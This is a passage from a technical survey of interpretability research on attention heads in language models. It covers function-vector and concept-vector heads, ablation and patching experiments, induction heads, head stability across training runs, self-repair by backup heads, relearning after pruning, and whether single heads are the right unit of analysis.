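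Cosine similarity ignores the length of a head's output. Suppose one head writes a vector of length 0.1 with a cosine of 0.9, and another writes a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3. The first adds 0.09 in the concept's direction and the second adds 3, yet the first ranks higher. The score can also miss a head whose output points in the concept's direction only after a later layer transforms it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their score isn't causal, and that a chosen group may include heads that don't matter or leave out heads that do. The score is best seen as a way to find candidates using little compute.

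*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, in which every word has a row. It rebuilds each head's outputs using only the rows for country names, adding one row at a time, and ranks the heads by how much of the variation in their outputs these rows explain. In Mistral-7B, flipping the signs of the top eight heads' outputs noticeably lowered scores on trivia questions whose answer is a country, and lowered scores on other questions less. Doing the same to random heads with the same spread across layers had no significant effect. A simpler ranking, by the average logit each head gives to country names, picked heads whose flipping lowered scores on both kinds of question equally.

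### Heads that tell the model which task to do

Patching starts from the answer instead. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "clean →". To answer "dirty", the model has to work out from the examples that it should give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that pass this information to the end of the prompt:

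1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer show any relation.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1.
4. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises, and average the rise over prompts and tasks.

As a formula:

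patching score(h) = average of [P(right answer, with h replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement)]

The heads with the highest scores are *function-vector heads*. The sum of their average outputs for one task is the task's *function vector*. Todd and colleagues used the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. They added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts that contained a single word and no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures cover only words for which the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

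The vector also worked in ordinary prose. After a sentence opening such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. This is good evidence that the vector is enough to trigger the task when the rest of the network is in place. Its effect falls sharply when the researchers add it in the late layers, where little computation remains, so the vector doesn't carry out the task itself, and the knowledge that "dirty" is the opposite of "clean" must come from somewhere else.

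Different sets of heads can produce equally effective vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs on a task deviate from an average, instead of searching for them by patching. For language tasks, only two in ten of the selected heads were also chosen by the patching score, but the best vector from each selection scored 0.40 when transferred to new prompts.

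### Scoring heads by how they group prompts

Function vectors work in many settings, so they might represent the model's abstract concepts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether they stay the same when the prompt's format changes. The study covers seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appears in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There are 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

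The researchers scored every head in two Llama and two Qwen models in two ways. The first is Todd and colleagues' patching score, averaged over all three formats. The second comes from *representational similarity analysis*, a technique from neuroscience. It compares the similarities between a head's outputs with the similarities that a hypothesis predicts:

1. Record the head's output at the end of each prompt.
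2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Label each pair 1 if both prompts illustrate the same relation and 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the similarities and the labels. This is the ordinary correlation after replacing each number by its rank.

concept score(h) = Spearman correlation, over all pairs i and j, between cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) and the label for i and j

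An invented example with four prompts shows what the score rewards. Head P groups prompts by relation, and head Q groups them by format:

| Pair of prompts | Label | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended / antonym, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plural, open-ended / plural, multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, open-ended / plural, open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice / plural, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
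| Antonym, open-ended / plural, multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym, multiple-choice / plural, open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head P scores 1 and head Q scores −0.5. In practice, even an excellent head scores below 1. With seven equally common relations and no tied similarities, the maximum is about 0.6. The heads with the highest scores are *concept-vector heads*, and the sum of their outputs is a *concept vector*.

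The two scores picked out heads at similar depths in the network, but rarely the same heads:

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared by the two top-20 lists | Shared by the two top-100 lists | Expected by chance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

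The heads that group prompts by concept are mostly different from the heads that make the right answer more likely, but the two sets are related. Opiełka and colleagues emphasise how little the two lists overlap. That is fair for the top 20 heads, but the top-100 lists share roughly three to seven times as many heads as two random lists would.

Function vectors grouped the prompts mainly by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors for prompts with the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the relation, while vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. Concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by relation, but format still had some influence, with an average similarity of 0.55 between vectors for prompts of the same question type. Function vectors still grouped by format when the researchers changed the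 multiple-choice prompts to ask for a word, as the other prompts did, instead of a letter, so the difference in the type of answer does not fully explain the grouping.

Function vectors can share a concept even when they are nearly at right angles. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, with all the different parts at right angles to each other. Two different relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9. The same relation in two formats has a cosine of only 0.1, even though both contain the same concept part. These lengths are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in Llama quite well.

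Patching between formats gives some support to this reading. When Opiełka and colleagues put a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into shuffled open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Later layers could evidently use something in that output despite the change of format. The heads with the largest effects again came mostly from the function-vector list, and none of the top five concept-vector heads was among them. Patching in the other direction, into multiple-choice prompts, raised the probability by at most 0.02, so that test was too weak to identify much.

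### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues also added both kinds of vector to new prompts to see what each contributes. Each prompt gives three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two examples of English-to-French translation and then a new word. Without an added vector, the model tends to continue with the translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of *salé* and 2% to the antonym "sweet".

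The researchers then added an antonym vector taken from separate prompts in one of the three formats. The table gives the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

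"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet" and "mild". The function vector from French prompts therefore carried over both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly carried over the bracket that comes before the answer letter. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

This example covers a single word, and the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the vectors' strength and the number of heads, so it may make the method look better than it is. The same trade-off appeared less clearly across all the relations and models. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched but often lost it when they didn't. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects.

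Another test used prompts with Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors taken from English antonym prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, not the English one. The vector seems to strengthen "give the opposite" while the prompt determines the language. This is close to what An and colleagues mean by a pattern that a model can reuse in another setting.

However, concept vectors did almost nothing on prompts with no examples, whereas function vectors can start a task from a word alone. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors set up a task, while concept vectors can only adjust one that the prompt has already introduced. They leave open how the two sets of heads are related. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation that function-vector heads then act on, or they might form a separate backup.

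### Removing both kinds of head in 17 models

If concept-vector heads did not contribute to the answer, removing them should hurt performance no more than removing random heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, which shares three authors with the "salty" study, tested this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns. In the pattern AAABAAA, for example, the next item is B, so "pen pen pen hat pen pen pen" continues with "hat". Each prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern with different words, and the question listed four possible answers.

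The researchers ranked the heads in several ways, removed them from the top of each ranking by setting their outputs to zero, and subtracted the damage from removing equally many random heads. One ranking used the similarity between a head's outputs and the brain activity of people solving the same patterns. The figures are averages over the models at the point where each ranking did the most damage:

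| Ranking | Accuracy lost beyond random removal | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score (concept-vector heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated items | 11.2 points | 15.5% |

Removing concept-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. This qualifies the earlier split between heads that represent a concept and heads that drive behaviour. The results may conflict partly because patching restores one head at a time in a prompt whose examples make no sense, while cumulative removal takes out a large group of heads and leaves the examples intact. Cumulative removal can therefore reveal heads that matter only together, or only once the concept is present. The latter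 possibility fits the finding that concept vectors strengthen a task already in the prompt.

Overlap with function-vector heads could also explain some of the damage. Removing 19.5% of the heads will remove many function-vector heads by chance alone, and the top-100 lists in the "salty" study overlapped more than chance would predict. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports the same problem with *induction heads*, the copying heads of an induction circuit. In its 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads overlapped little or not at all, but each group typically scored higher than 90–95% of all heads on the other group's measure.

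At first, removing induction heads from those models seemed to damage their ability to learn a task from examples. But when the researchers spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did only about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm. The pattern-completion study reports no equivalent test that removes concept-vector heads and spares function-vector heads, so it is unknown how much of the 20.7 points is due to concept-vector heads alone.

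Depth also complicates the comparison, because the random sets came from the whole network. A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 70B shows how much depth can matter. It tested *novelty heads*, which attend to the item that occurs only once in the pattern. Removing 800 of them in order of score lowered accuracy by only 8 points, to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads took it below 50%. But removing just 130 novelty heads from roughly the same middle layers as another group lowered accuracy by 15 points.

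Losing the pattern alone also cannot explain the largest drops in accuracy. In the same Llama model, removing 125 function-vector heads cut accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, and removing 800 cut it to zero. A model that had lost only the pattern could still pick one of the four options and be right about a quarter of the time. A model with zero accuracy has probably lost the ability to answer in the required form, which is consistent with function vectors carrying the answer format as well as the concept.

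### Copying meanings and copying tokens

The separation is clearer for a simpler ability, copying text. A model can copy token by token or by carrying over the meaning of whole words. Both methods give the same result for ordinary English, but nonsense has to be copied token by token, while translation benefits only from copying meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found largely separate heads for each method.

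They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random string followed by "w". The model should continue with "ax". To score a head:

1. Run the model on this prompt and save the head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w".
2. Replace the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
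3. Run the altered prompt with the saved output in place.
4. Record how much the probability of "ax" rises.

concept copying score(h) = average over words of [P(second token, with h patched) − P(second token, without patching)]

The second token matters because the edit is made one position before the one that predicts it. A head that only copies the next token would help predict "w", but a head that makes "ax" more likely must use information from further ahead. Feucht and colleagues infer that such a head carries the whole word, and they call these heads *concept induction heads*. To find *token induction heads*, they use random tokens and measure the effect on the next one. They select both kinds by patching, whereas researchers select concept-vector heads by similarity, so concept induction heads and concept-vector heads are not the same.

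The attention patterns fit this account. When the next word is "windowpane", token induction heads attend to its first token and concept induction heads attend to its last, where earlier research suggests that models gather a word's meaning. But single heads have tiny effects, and even the strongest concept induction head in Llama-2-7B raised the second token's probability by only 0.0011. Heads could also raise the probability of the second of two random tokens, though the largest of these effects were at most a third as large.

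Removing groups of heads gave much larger effects. The researchers gave models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, and replaced the heads' outputs with their averages on ordinary text. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Second list | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
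| The same nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |

This is much stronger evidence of selectivity than a single drop in accuracy. If one group were more important in general, removing it would hurt both translation and nonsense copying. The last row shows that English copying survives the loss of either group, so a researcher who tested only that task would wrongly conclude that neither group matters.

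With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it had been copying exactly. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line with the same result.

The separation isn't universal. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token induction heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on far less text (0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the other models) and may not have fully separated the two methods. The contrast was also weaker for single-token words, where copying a token and copying a word are harder to tell apart.

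### Different functions behind the same loss

Removing either the function-vector heads or the concept induction heads caused a similarly large drop in translation performance. By this measure, either group could equally be said to "store" translation. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two groups by moving their outputs between prompts.

In one test, researchers took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a prompt that translates the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They then inserted these outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child", so the inserted outputs changed the meaning of the answer but not its language.

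Function-vector heads did the reverse. A model translating a German word into Russian produced the right word in English when given these heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt. Translation needs both the word's meaning and the target language, so a drop in accuracy after removing heads doesn't show which was lost. The division between the two kinds of head was less clear in other cases. Function-vector head outputs from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt failed to switch the Chinese output to Italian. In both Llama models, the top concept induction head was also the top function-vector head.

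Removing heads can also lower accuracy without weakening the model's representation of the concept. In the pattern-completion study, removing 130 repetition heads from Llama 3.1 70B cut accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%. But the measure of concept representation in later heads, which compares how those heads group items in two formats, rose slightly from 0.401 to 0.427, and a classifier trained on the intact model's later heads still identified the pattern every time.

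The classifier scored 100%, so the pattern was readable even on the 29.5% of questions that the intact model got wrong. On those questions, the model had trouble using the pattern or producing the answer. A perfect score can hide partial damage, since the classifier might succeed with much less information than the heads normally carry, but the similarity measure had no such ceiling and didn't fall either.

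*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found a related gap in everyday reasoning, such as judging whether Chicago is still north of someone who turns around. The correct answer is the same whether the landmark is Chicago or a painting, yet both people and models did better with distant places than with nearby objects. The models had internal representations of both the abstract structure and the particular content. When the researchers disturbed each kind, the content-sensitive parts had more influence on how closely a model's answers matched people's. Because this measures similarity to human answers, including mistakes, it doesn't show that the abstract parts contribute little to correct answers.

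Showing that a concept is stored in certain heads takes more evidence than a drop in accuracy when those heads are removed. The heads' outputs should be similar whenever the concept is the same, even if the words and format change. Moving those outputs into another prompt should transfer the concept without changing the rest of the answer. If the heads are supposed to supply the concept to later layers, removing them should also make the concept harder to decode from those layers. Concept induction heads come closest to meeting these criteria. They have passed the test of moving outputs between prompts and a removal test with a contrasting task, but they carry the meanings of words rather than rules.

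An and colleagues' experiment on T5 would suit the first two tests because tasks A and B express one grammar in two vocabularies. "Soke incurve huave the soon upon" and "Emma liked that a girl saw" have the same structure. If the 36 heads with the highest DPC hold the grammar, their outputs for these two sentences should be more alike than those for sentences with the same words in a different structure. Patching the outputs from one sentence into another should change how the model arranges verbs and brackets, but not which nouns and verbs it writes.

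## Retraining and recovery after heads are removed

Researchers have tested whether training the same kind of model again produces similar heads for a concept, and whether a model that loses those heads permanently loses the concept. Both would be expected if those heads permanently stored the concept, but the results support neither prediction in its simple form. Most of the tests involved abilities simpler than grammar.

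### Matching heads between training runs

Suppose a researcher trains the same design twice on the same data, starting from different random weights. Head 3 in layer 5 of one model has no natural partner in the other, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore matched heads by where they attend:

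1. Run two of the trained models on the same 100 prompts, and record each head's attention weights between all pairs of tokens.
2. Take one head from the first model. Calculate the cosine similarity between its weights and those of each head in the same layer of the second model, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which identifies the best match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with every other copy of the model, and average the results.

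As a formula:

stability(h) = average over copies of [highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer]

A stability of 1 means that every copy has a head with the same attention pattern.

The researchers applied this to 26 designs. They trained 50 copies of each of the 24 designs with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and five copies of each of the other two, which were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small. In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores slightly but left the same dip.

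Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, made heads recur more reliably in the 8- and 12-layer models but hardly changed the models' perplexity.

The residual stream was steadier than the heads, but the comparison is rough because the researchers measured the two differently. For the stream, they compared how each model's vectors for the 100 prompts relate to one another, so two models can score as similar even if they use different directions for the same information. That score isn't directly comparable to the cosine between attention weights, which they used for the heads.

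### What the attention patterns leave out

The stability score compares heads only by where they attend. It ignores the value vectors and the output projection, so it can't show what the heads write to the residual stream or what effect that has. Two heads that both attend from the verb to its subject would count as a perfect match even if one passed on the subject's number and the other its meaning. The score could also be low for two heads that supply the same information from different tokens.

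A stability of 0.70 also doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recurred. If one head gives four tokens weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.25, their cosine similarity is 0.69, even though the first puts most of its weight on one token and the second weights all four equally. Prompt length also affects stability, because every head must give the first token a weight of 1 when it is the only token available. All heads therefore have the same weight at that position, which counts for more in a short prompt. This may partly explain why stability fell as Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

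Some of the dip in the middle layers may come from how the heads were matched. Heads in the early and late layers resembled their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers did. A head in an early layer therefore has several potential close matches, and more than one head can be matched to the same head.

The researchers also zero-ablated each head and compared the resulting rise in perplexity with the head's stability. In later layers, ablating unstable heads tended to raise perplexity more than ablating stable ones, but the correlations were small and noisy.

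An and colleagues found most of their high-DPC heads at T5's encoder-decoder boundary. These middle layers don't correspond to that boundary, because GPT-style models have a single stack of layers. The dip at layer 5 therefore doesn't indicate whether T5's heads would recur.

### The same ability in different heads

Fittschen and colleagues avoided the numbering problem by starting three training runs from the same random transformer layers, so a given head began with identical weights each time. The runs differed in their embeddings, tokenizer and order of data. All three models formed induction heads, 12 in total, but no head became an induction head in more than one run.

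When the three runs instead started from layers that the researchers had already trained on English, only four different heads ended up as induction heads in any run. Three of them did so in every run, and those three were already induction heads before the new training began.

An and colleagues started every main T5 run from the same pre-trained weights. If the same heads had a high DPC in each run, the most likely explanation would be that the runs had inherited them from those weights. A T5 pre-trained from a different random initialization might use different heads.

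Whether heads recur also depends on what counts as the same head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways heads in two models can match: they can have the same function, have similar positions, appear at similar times in training, connect to other heads in similar ways, or have similar places in the space of possible weights. He treats having the same function as the minimum requirement.

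Trott then examined heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. He identified these heads only by their attention, so the study has the same limitation as Bali and colleagues'.

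He and colleagues instead tested how heads affect the model's answers, by patching them in ten runs of Pythia-160m on the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". Patching the most influential head switched the model's answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run, but on only 23.6% in another. Four runs needed two heads to pass the researchers' 90% threshold, and three runs needed three. For subject–verb agreement, the smallest sets found had two to four heads, depending on the run.

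The heads behind an ability can also change within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over that period, the share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set they found grew from one head to five, with several reversals. A set just above the threshold for sufficiency can drop below it after a tiny change, which probably accounts for some of the reversals, but not for a fall from 93% to 29%. Someone who located the ability halfway through training would have had the wrong set of heads by the end, and could not have detected the change from the model's accuracy.

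### How to test whether abstract heads recur

These results do not show whether heads for an abstract concept, such as An and colleagues' grammar, come back when a model is trained again. Testing this would require repeating the pre-training, since the T5 that started from random weights learned almost nothing reusable from task A. Researchers would need to confirm that each new model had learned the grammar, using a control like task C, and then choose candidate heads in every model by the same rule.

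The hard part is matching the candidates across models. Their output vectors can't be compared directly, because the same direction can represent different things in different models' residual streams. Researchers could instead patch the candidates between sentences in every model and compare how the sentence structure changes. They could also calculate the concept score that Opiełka and colleagues used, since it depends only on similarities within one model.

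Researchers should apply the same matching procedure to random heads from the same layers, to measure how well heads match by chance. They should also match groups of heads as well as single heads, because a function that one head performs in one run may require five in another.

Suitable models already exist for simpler concepts. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine runs of Pythia-14M, each with 154 saved checkpoints, to compare when and where heads arise that may help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Models that small may not learn anything as abstract as a transferable grammar.

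### How a backup head hides a loss

Even within a single trained model, removing a head may not remove all of its contribution. Suppose the logit of "are" is 4 higher than that of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Head A supplies 3 of this gap and the rest of the model supplies 1. Head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 when A is missing, so removing A only reduces the gap to 3.

| Heads removed | Logit gap | Fall in the gap | Probability of "are" |
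|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| A | 3 | 1 | 95% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 73% |

(The probabilities assume that the model is choosing only between "are" and "is".)

Removing A lowers the gap by only 1, a third of what A contributes, and removing B has no effect. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all. The contrast is sharper in log loss, which rises by 0.03 when A is removed and by 0.29 when both are removed.

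Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation, or *self-repair*, as follows:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

For the gap in the example, this gives −1 − (−3) = 2. A negative result for a helpful head would mean that removing it also disrupted later components.

### Self-repair in trained models

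McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the replacement also removed information that later layers use and so should have lowered the logit by at least that much.

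In one example, researchers ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed far more than before. Most other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, so training had never involved disabling parts of it.

Rushing and Nanda found the same effect on ordinary text when they removed single heads, a less drastic change than removing a whole layer. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in the later layers had some self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and for any one head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

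They argue that this is less damaging to searches for important heads than it may seem. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance leaves them near the top of the ranking. Heads near the cutoff are most at risk of being missed. Perfect or excessive repair is a more serious problem, and it can occur on the narrow sets of prompts that researchers often use to study a single concept.

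### Compensation without a second store

Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation, so self-repair does not prove that the model keeps a second copy of the concept. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger, including those that support the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

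In one test, researchers ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could compensate. Zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. The researchers recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed while using it.

Compensation can also come from a component that had been offsetting the head's output. If a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the last feed-forward layer to small groups of such neurons, which varied by prompt. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found attention heads that behave in the same way. In GPT-2 small, two heads that normally lower the logit of the right name accounted for 39%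 of the self-repair on the "Mary" and "John" task. When the main heads are removed, these two attend less to the name and so suppress it less, without taking over any knowledge.

Later layers cancel part of what earlier layers add even when no heads have been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Each layer also corrected more strongly when the previous layer's output was larger. If an ablation shrinks a layer's output, the next layer should therefore cancel less, which would make the ablation's effect look smaller. However, they measured whole layers and found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this correction can't explain the self-repair there.

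### Finding backups that do nothing until needed

Real backups also exist, as in GPT-2 small's name task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three main name-moving heads, and the logit gap fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the study held those eight at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the loss, the gap fell by a further 0.57. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times the total damage from removing each one alone.

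A backup that is completely inactive looks exactly like a useless head in the intact model, so the study scores heads by how much their importance grows:

growth(h) = effect of removing h once the main heads are gone − effect of removing h from the intact model

In the invented example, B's effect on the logit gap grows from 0 to 2, whereas the study uses changes in the logits of all tokens, weighted by their probability. In GPT-2 small, a known backup ranked above another head chosen at random 94% of the time. The best score calculated from the intact model ranked the backup higher 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result isn't just a general response to damage.

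The method must start from a known set of main heads, and its predictions were weaker elsewhere. Across four groups of heads, including those for copying repeated text, the correlation between a head's growth score and how much it contributed to the repair averaged only 0.12.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that "backup" may be the wrong word for these heads. On general text, the backup name-movers sometimes move names while the rest of the model is intact. They may do the same job as the main heads, except when an earlier head has already done it. If so, the ability belongs to the larger group, and the main heads are the first to act. This explanation may not apply to every ability, since Rushing and Nanda saw little sign of self-repair for induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token.

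### Relearning a concept after pruning

Self-repair happens at once, without any change to the weights, but further training gives a damaged model another way to recover. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this with neurons, which are single units, rather than attention heads. They trained DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words, to label names in text, and ranked its neurons by how differently they respond to place names. They then pruned the top half and retrained the model on the same task.

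Pruning reduced the F1 score, which combines how many names the model finds with how many of its labels are right, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928. The last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names before pruning, but layer 4 of 6 had the largest share after retraining.

Neurons that took on place names had often responded to related concepts before retraining. One had responded most strongly to "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among others. After retraining, it responded most strongly to a set that included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues warn that the relationship between a neuron's old and new concepts is still unclear.

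The experiment shows that pruning half the neurons doesn't prevent a model from learning the task again. It is weaker evidence that the concept survived and moved elsewhere. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned them from scratch. The recovery also wasn't especially fast, since the original training took only three passes. Neurons are ranked relative to each other, so some will always count as the most responsive to place names, however little the model knows about them.

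Lo and colleagues' results for DistilGPT2 also cast doubt on whether they had removed the right neurons, because the chosen neurons mattered less than random ones. Pruning the place-name neurons lowered the model's F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. After eight passes of retraining, the model without the place-name neurons scored 0.507, well above its original 0.434, so some of its apparent recovery was ordinary improvement from more training.

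The closest evidence for attention heads comes from Voita and colleagues' translation encoder. As gates removed some heads during training, a few of the remaining heads took on grammatical functions.

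## Whether a single head is the right unit

When we ask which heads store a concept, we assume that the boundaries between heads are also boundaries between functions. There is some evidence for this, but also evidence that many functions occupy only part of a head or extend over several. In Voita and colleagues' encoder, the heads that took on grammatical functions had previously attended to neighbouring words, and such a head may do both.

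### The case for heads

Each head adds its own term to the residual stream, and models have few enough heads to test one by one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024, while Llama's feed-forward networks contain about 459,000 neurons.

Some heads have distinct roles, which is a reason beyond convenience to treat the head as a unit. Removing the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama halved the model's score on word problems but left its reading and common sense almost intact. That would be surprising if the model's functions did not follow head boundaries at all.

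In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for roles without first choosing a task. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of general text, recorded the size of each head's output at every token, and grouped heads whose outputs grew and shrank together. They then compared the groups with the 26 heads that earlier research had sorted into seven roles in the "Mary" and "John" task. In their main analysis, 81% of these heads were in the group that contained most heads with the same role, against about 66% when the researchers shuffled the role labels. Heads with the same role therefore tend to be active on the same tokens of ordinary text, though the difference is modest.

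Attention heads that seem redundant can respond to different patterns. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined two induction heads, heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Both help the model continue a repeated sequence, but head 1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row have appeared before. When the researchers altered real text so that only one token matched, head 1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

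### Several jobs in one head

The same study also provides some of the best evidence against treating heads as single units. Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small. Its input was the results of all 12 heads, laid end to end before the output projection. Each direction that the autoencoder learned, called a feature, therefore has one slice per head, and the slices show which heads it mainly comes from:

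share of feature i from head k = length of slice k / sum of the lengths of all 12 slices

The researchers inspected the ten features with the largest share from each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions.

That estimate depends on human judgement about which features are related, and a pattern obvious at one level of abstraction may be invisible at another. The share also comes from the autoencoder's weights, so it doesn't measure how often a head uses a feature, and a head that does one job almost all the time could still count as having several.

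The researchers checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and to continue web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a dataset for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing head 2 raised the log loss most on both datasets.

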